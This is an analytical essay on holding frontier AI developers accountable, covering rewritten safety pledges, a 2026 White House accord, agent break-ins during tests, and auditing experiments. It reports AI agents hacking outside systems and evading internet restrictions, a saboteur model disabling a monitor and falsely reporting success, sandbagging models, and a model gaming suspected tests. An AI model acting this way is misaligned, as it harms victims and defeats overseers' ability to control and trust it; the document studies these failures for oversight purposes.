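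In 2025, the non-profit SaferAI scored companies' risk management, and no company got more than 35%. According to TIME, Anthropic came first, and Google DeepMind got 20% despite good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. SaferAI's founder also criticised Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without publishing safety information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was committed to developing AI safely. A general statement like this is much harder for outsiders to check than a promise to publish test results before every release.

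### Promises that companies rewrite

Unlike a law, a voluntary promise is something a company can change when it finds it inconvenient. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

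The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone gives up its place at the frontier and loses its influence over how its rivals behave, so its pause may not make anybody safer. A promise that the company would never have kept also gives governments false reassurance. If competition makes it impossible for one company to pause, officials are better off knowing this.

Critics reply that Anthropic's change weakened everyone else's promises. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. None of these companies has offered to stop first, and several now say they would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

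These conditions make a promise almost impossible to break. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other one does. Both keep their promises if they pause together or if neither ever pauses. To prove that one company broke its promise, an outsider has to show that the other had already paused. If the condition is a significant lead, the outsider also needs to know how good each company's unreleased models are, which only the companies know.

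Rewriting promises also distorts the scores. A company that makes ten promises and keeps seven scores 70%. If it withdraws the three it broke, it scores 100% without doing anything differently. Researchers can correct for this by scoring companies against the original text and recording every deletion. The institute's experts did this informally when they criticised the lost pledge, but they still gave Anthropic a B− for its framework, the highest grade in that category. They liked its detailed risk tiers, the executive responsible for the policy, and the plans for outsiders to check that the company follows its own procedures. Anthropic now tells outsiders quite a lot about how it manages danger, although it has promised less about what it will do when the danger is too great.

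Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract over them. This is better evidence of commitment than any published document because it cost the company money. But when journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If a developer can't see how customers use its models, neither the developer nor anyone scoring its promises can be sure that those customers respect its limits.

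### The White House Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

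Each company is supposed to set up four layers of control. First, it monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor also checks the monitoring. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

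The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the firm warns could raise antitrust concerns.

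In October, Trump put the Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, reports that the force adopted a charter at its first meeting and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Clayton said the force had also set out a "protocol and path" for ensuring companies carry out the accord.

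Members of the force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline has passed, so nobody can say whether the companies will meet them, but we can already ask which milestones an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Milestone | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
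| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side publishes it | What the auditor may see and what it finds |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for setting up internal controls | Whether the company made the announcement | Whether the controls work |
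| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | That a meeting took place, if the company says so | What the committee asked and what changed afterwards |

The announcement is the only milestone outsiders can verify without further help from the company, because it only requires the company to publish something. The board meeting is the weakest milestone, because a company that "aims" to hold one has arguably kept its word even if no meeting takes place.

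Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. The accord's deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when nobody set up a way to monitor the companies. The accord also applies to a smaller group, most of which train frontier models. It is much weaker on verification. None of the reported milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a company could meet both deadlines without the public learning anything about the safety of its models.

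The accord also leaves unclear who would hold the companies to account in Bovens's sense. The board committee is part of the company, and the company chooses and pays the auditor, which may affect the auditor's honesty. The Super Intelligence Force is outside the companies and can question them, but the accord doesn't let it impose penalties. It might be able to rely on other law. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face action under the Federal Trade Commission's authority over deceptive practices, though a company probably wouldn't face action for hiring a lenient auditor.

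The force also has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If that period began when Trump announced the force on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the second deadline, leaving the force almost no time to check whether the companies kept their promises.

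## What the incidents of 2026 showed about disclosure and response

The White House Accord calls for companies to make sure that their models don't hack into other systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other systems during tests. None of the companies intended this, and some of the break-ins did little damage. But a small accident is a useful test of accountability, because it shows who finds out, and when, if no disaster makes it public.

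Four cases have enough of a public record to compare. For each, we can ask who noticed the incident, how long it took everyone else to find out, who investigated, and what happened to the developer as a result.

| Case | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew | First outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Parliamentary hearing, 6 October |
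| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | METR and Redwood's report, 26 August |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Tests from April | Between 21 and 30 July | Anthropic says it told them | 30 July | METR review, planned in August |
| Google: three companies | May | End of July | Google says it told them | 18 September | Press report, September |

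### One victim's alarm

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and that a day later it connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face.

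The other three cases were discovered because of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Australian break-in while looking for similar incidents. Google heard about its case from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI models. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google only after learning about Hugging Face. No government body was the first to notice any of the four break-ins, and all of them might still be unknown if Hugging Face's staff had been less alert.

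OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days after that. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

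The people who run OpenAI's incident response had not understood what the agents were doing, even though other employees had seen part of it. A duty to report incidents to the government would not have helped much in June, because a company can only report what it has recognised as an incident.

### Where the twelve weeks went

An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. The Australian government did not hear about the break-in for 12 weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

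OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for up to 54 days. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. The agency, which is responsible for Medicare, didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Its staff then spent several days confirming the problem, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, someone in the responsible minister's office suggested briefing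 the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers a break-in could have removed most of the 29 days after discovery, but none of the 54 days before it. Shortening the earlier period required OpenAI to monitor its agents better, which it says it now does. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company watches its models in real time during training tests, and that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

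Government agencies can be slow to disclose incidents too. Auditors examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had to report to the privacy regulator. In 71% of them, the agency took at least 50 days after discovering the breach to report it, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took less time, at 29 days, but breaches of personal data may take longer to assess, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any personal data.

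The government was also slow to tell the public. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity texted that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the break-in without the government's consent. The prime minister announced the break-in about two weeks after the email arrived. The messages became public on 23 November, only because a senator had asked for them.

Still, the Australian case comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than the other three. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly answered questions from a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that chief executive Sam Altman had declined to attend. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". A government task force is considering whether OpenAI broke the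 law, and the government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

But the committee could question OpenAI only because OpenAI had sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might not have been discovered otherwise.

### Telling the victims but not the public

Google knew by the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies, and confirmed it publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google had told the companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, notified authorities. It saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage and had stopped after identifying the companies as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026)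 reports that Google considered this a sign that its safety checks had worked.

Google has a reasonable case for not publicising the incident. The people who needed to change their passwords knew about it, and a rule that forced companies to publicise every harmless mishap would produce many reports of little value. But Google itself judged the incident harmless, and outsiders couldn't check whether the model had really stopped because they didn't know about the incident.

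Silence also hid what the cases had in common. Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran the tests that went wrong at Google and Anthropic, as well as those in similar cases at OpenAI and Meta. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes the firm as saying that it told all the relevant companies in late July and has fixed the problems on its side. A source also told her that the companies and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the fault lay in the supply chain for testing, not in four separate models. Outside testing is meant to reduce the danger from a model, but the way these tests were arranged added to it.

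Anthropic was much quicker than Google. It searched 141,006 test runs and published its three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. But the search missed a set of runs, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records for a review by METR, the research organisation that had investigated OpenAI. Those runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic describes in its later assessment of the incidents.

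### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face case, is the fullest outside investigation of any of these incidents. OpenAI invited the reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood, who spent six days at its offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

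The reviewers saw more than most outsiders have. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents at work. These records included the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it reasons. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the reviewers' questions. OpenAI didn't pay the reviewers but supplied the free computing credits that Frazier criticised.

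OpenAI also gave the reviewers a much larger set of records after they wrote that the first set was incomplete. For their first two visits, it had selected about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers tested the larger set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they now had the records of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

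OpenAI decided what the investigation was about. It chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. They ruled out everything else:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good
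- how far the intrusion had spread
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

An overseer deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would want to know nearly all of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to training and judge the developer's remedies. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

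OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The reviewers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

Nobody could read more than a thousand enormous records in six days, so the reviewers relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

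In a footnote, the reviewers say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they admit that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more trustworthy, but it also confirms the theorists' worry about overseers who depend on a company's cooperation. METR thinks the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

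Two weeks later, a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) illustrated what the terms had left out. It cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. The researchers had needed no invitation from OpenAI, since the posts were on the open web. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. The wider pattern was outside METR and Redwood's seven questions, so they hadn't been careless. But a member of the public who read only their report would have underestimated the problem.

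The next investigation may be harder. METR and Redwood worked out why the agents acted as they did largely by reading their chains of thought. Blumenthal writes that OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers fear changes in its design will hinder such investigations. If they are right, a future reviewer could have every record and still not know why a model did something.

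### The order that worked in days

The year's most forceful public intervention came on 12 June, before any of these break-ins were known. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

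The order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the danger, having examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses of a kind that other available models share. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls.

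An outside body can make a frontier developer stop. One gave such an order, and the developer complied at considerable cost to its business. It is harder to say what the order was based on.

Critics call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". The president's officials decide each case as it comes, with no rule that other companies can look up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither side explained what had changed in the model, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or the government dropped a weak objection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which says that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and "work diligently" with the government on standards and releases,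 though it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to work diligently.

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty that month. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". He has an obvious interest in choosing his own customers, but a government that can grant and withhold permission without giving reasons can also reward its friends, and the public would have no way to tell.

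The need for speed is a strong argument for letting officials act first. Congress could not have passed a law in the days between the launch and the order, and if the flaw had been as bad as officials feared, a careful process could have ended after the damage was done. But the need for speed does little to justify never explaining the order, because the department could have published its reasons in July, once access was back and the danger had supposedly passed.

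Export controls were also poorly suited to the later cases. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing in-house and had no plans to send anywhere.

### Slower inquiries

Other public bodies have been asking questions since the summer. Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. The commission's chairman also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to get the same companies to carry out the accord. He may find it awkward to investigate the companies while negotiating with them.

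The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face in August, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena is more useful for oversight than an invitation because the company has less control over the dates and questions than OpenAI had with METR.

The European Commission has sent requests for information and, unlike CAISI and UK AISI, has legal powers to enforce them. But to judge whether its AI Office is an effective overseer, we would need to see how it responds to an answer it finds unsatisfactory.

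None of these inquiries has produced a public finding yet, while METR took four weeks to produce its own. Official investigators have more power than METR but are likely to need much longer. In the meantime, legislators and journalists have to work from METR's privately produced report, which had a restricted scope.

### Pauses that the companies chose

The companies themselves took the most expensive steps in response to the break-ins. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training. It also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review by METR.

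OpenAI went further in September, when it paused nearly all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

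These decisions deserve some credit. OpenAI behaved better than a sceptic would have predicted from its safety framework alone. It paused even though it had weakened its formal pledge to do so, and it gave up a product launch while its competitors carried on.

In pausing, OpenAI acted accountably, but no mechanism required it to. OpenAI decided that the problem was serious enough for a pause, which work the pause would cover and when the danger had passed. Nobody outside the company could check that the training had stopped, or insist on a third week. The importance of this became clear in August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after METR and Redwood published a report in which they were not allowed to consider whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate.

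It's also hard to know what caused the pauses. OpenAI may have been alarmed by its own models, or it may have wanted to act before subpoenas and hearings came. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic stop development altogether. If outside pressure played a part, the company was more accountable than any overseer's formal powers would suggest, but if it didn't, another pause would depend on who is running the company at the time.

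### The cases that nobody has disclosed

The four cases prove that such failures are possible, and they show that the delay at OpenAI was in noticing the break-in, while the delay at Google was in telling the public. They don't show how often such failures happen. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar point in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, when only two companies had disclosed incidents. It argued that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but did mean that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

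Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often break-ins happen. The search covered only one company's tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and it missed the January case. Four of the six runs also involved the same organisation, so they aren't six independent accidents.

The number of victims is also uncertain. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents and was still reviewing records from as far back as November 2025. In the week before the Australian hearing, it said the search was costing over $500,000 a day. A company that spends this much looking for its own mistakes and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

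The table probably underestimates disclosure delays for the same reason. If another developer's model broke into someone's systems in May and the developer still hasn't said so, the public has already waited longer than it did for Google's disclosure, but the case can't be added to the table until it is disclosed.

Employees are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about cases like that. The best-known to speak up in 2026 was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he gave up money by leaving before his shares had vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't make him right, and a prediction about humanity gives an investigator little to follow up. Anthropic reported its fourth break-in after he left, but by its own account it had found the case in August, so the timing doesn't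 show that he pressured the company into disclosing it.

An unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME that the Hugging Face affair felt like a big warning shot outside the company, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This remark is useful to overseers because it makes a factual claim that can be checked. Senator Blumenthal quoted it in his letter and asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. But a senator writing on his own can't compel a company to answer, even if the law protects the employee who prompted the question.

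## What experiments show about outside auditors

An employee can tell outsiders where to look, but an auditor still has to find the problem and report it honestly. Under the White House Accord, each company chooses and pays its own external auditor, who may play down a serious fault to keep the client. Even an honest auditor may miss the fault. Researchers have tested auditors' honesty in an experiment on factories and their skill in experiments on AI models.

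### Polluters who hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, brought in private pollution auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

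Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
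- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had reported that 93% were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

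Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. The old safeguards had focused on auditors' qualifications, but the bigger problem was that qualified auditors benefited from lying.

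### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

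The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may be chance. Pollution could fall without more plants complying because the dirtiest plants, which were furthest above the limit, made most of the cuts.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% above the limit, so only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report. As the inspection model predicts, honest audits change little without penalties, so audits under the accord would have to work through publicity, customers or some other law.

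### Why nobody knows which change worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Plants that still choose their own auditors can look for a lenient one, even with re-checks. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover it.

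Some evidence supports paying auditors according to their accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when this began in the second year, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. No comparable evidence supports paying auditors from a central pool. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that paying AI auditors this way would work if developers chose them.

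The researchers estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges that re-check the measurements started colluding with the auditors.

### Hiding a fault to see who finds it

Unlike a pollution auditor, who knows what to measure, an auditor of an AI model may not know what could be wrong with it. To test whether auditors can find an unknown fault, researchers train a fault into a model and give the model to people who don't know what the fault is. They call this an auditing game.

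Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that people wouldn't want. Anthropic trained its chatbot to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Four teams of people then investigated the chatbot.

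Four teams are too few to show reliably which tools help, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors, since an agent can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but when Anthropic ran many of them at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop them.

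Access made a large difference, because the agents needed tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside assessors usually work from public information and products, so most have neither kind of tool. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the model for other researchers to study, and a forum version of their post reports that it withstands black-box attacks, in which testers can only send inputs and read outputs.

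Three later experiments varied the difficulty. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can spot a model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Doing so might let a dangerous model pass as harmless. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

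| Experiment | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | AI agent | Chat, internal workings and training data | Found in 13% of attempts, or 42% with pooled findings |
| Deliberate underperformance (Taylor and colleagues) | Team of three or four people, 160 hours of work | Chat and internal workings | Judged 1 of 5 models correctly |
| The same models, second phase | The same team, 80 more hours | Also allowed to train the models | Judged 2 of 5 correctly |
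| Open sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | One person with an AI agent, two hours | About 2,100 automated test conversations per audit | Judged 5 of 5 correctly |
| 14 hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | AI agent | Chat alone | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| The same 56 models | AI agent | Chat and the best extra tool | Found in 58.0% of attempts |

### Concealment and false alarms

Samuel Bowman, the auditor who judged every model correctly, had the easiest task because the sabotaging models did not hide what they did. One of them, asked to repair a program that watches for dangerous AI behaviour, switched off the detection and reported that the problem was solved. Bowman also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so his result suggests that a skilled insider would notice blatant sabotage. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider would catch a model that is trying to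 look harmless.

Taylor and colleagues set a much harder problem. One team trained models to fool the auditors on the other team, and gave the harmless models habits that looked suspicious. This is more like auditing a dishonest developer than one whose training has gone wrong by accident. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

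Such auditors would mislead a regulator. They accused half of the guilty models and all of the innocent ones, so a developer would have been safer breaking the rule. Five models are far too few to estimate real error rates, and auditors might be more cautious if an accusation had consequences. But the result is a good reason not to impose a large fine on a company based on a single audit.

The success rates in *AuditBench* don't account for false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. The agent also got ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success. A real auditor must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, and loses credibility by sending a developer ten accusations of which nine are false.

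### What kind of access helps

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the best auditing tools did not need access to the model's internals. In the most successful one, a helper model wrote many different openings of raw text and the audited model continued them, without the usual division into a user's questions and an assistant's answers. Tools for examining the model's internals helped with some models, but one meant to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The auditing agent sometimes had useful evidence but ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or drew the wrong conclusion.

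Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that internal access was essential. The tools in *AuditBench* didn't include a search of the training data, and the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the results may not reflect what an expert could do with the same tools. How much the tools helped also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. That tool added little for models that had learned from examples and had also received the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing.

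An audit contract that promises "full access" could therefore omit the access auditors need, or give it to someone who can't use it. The contract should list each kind of access. Even the outside tool in *AuditBench* needs raw text input, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. Taylor and colleagues' auditors did better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove deception. But a developer could use the method to remove hidden underperformance without first detecting it.

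Access to records is of little use without time to read them. The AI agent in the sabotage experiment flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. Bowman caught those two by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. METR and Redwood's reviewers also relied on AI agents to read OpenAI's records, so auditors need to budget for people who can check what the agents report.

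### Models that notice the test

In Gujarat, factories knew when auditors would visit and could prepare by running their filters that day. Frontier AI models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so something similar might happen in an AI audit without anyone at the company intending it.

In one test, a supposed employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to release another model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur asked whether the situation was "real or a test" and considered that obeying the rules in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused the request. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have rated it well. The researchers list models that recognise tests as a problem for future work, so Bowman's perfect score doesn't show that an audit would catch such a model.

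Developers can make tests more realistic by sharing materials from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. The average realism score of its tests rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic tests, so in this case the artificial tests hadn't missed much. Outsiders would still need these materials, which only the developer has, to find out whether that holds for other kinds of misbehaviour.

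### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

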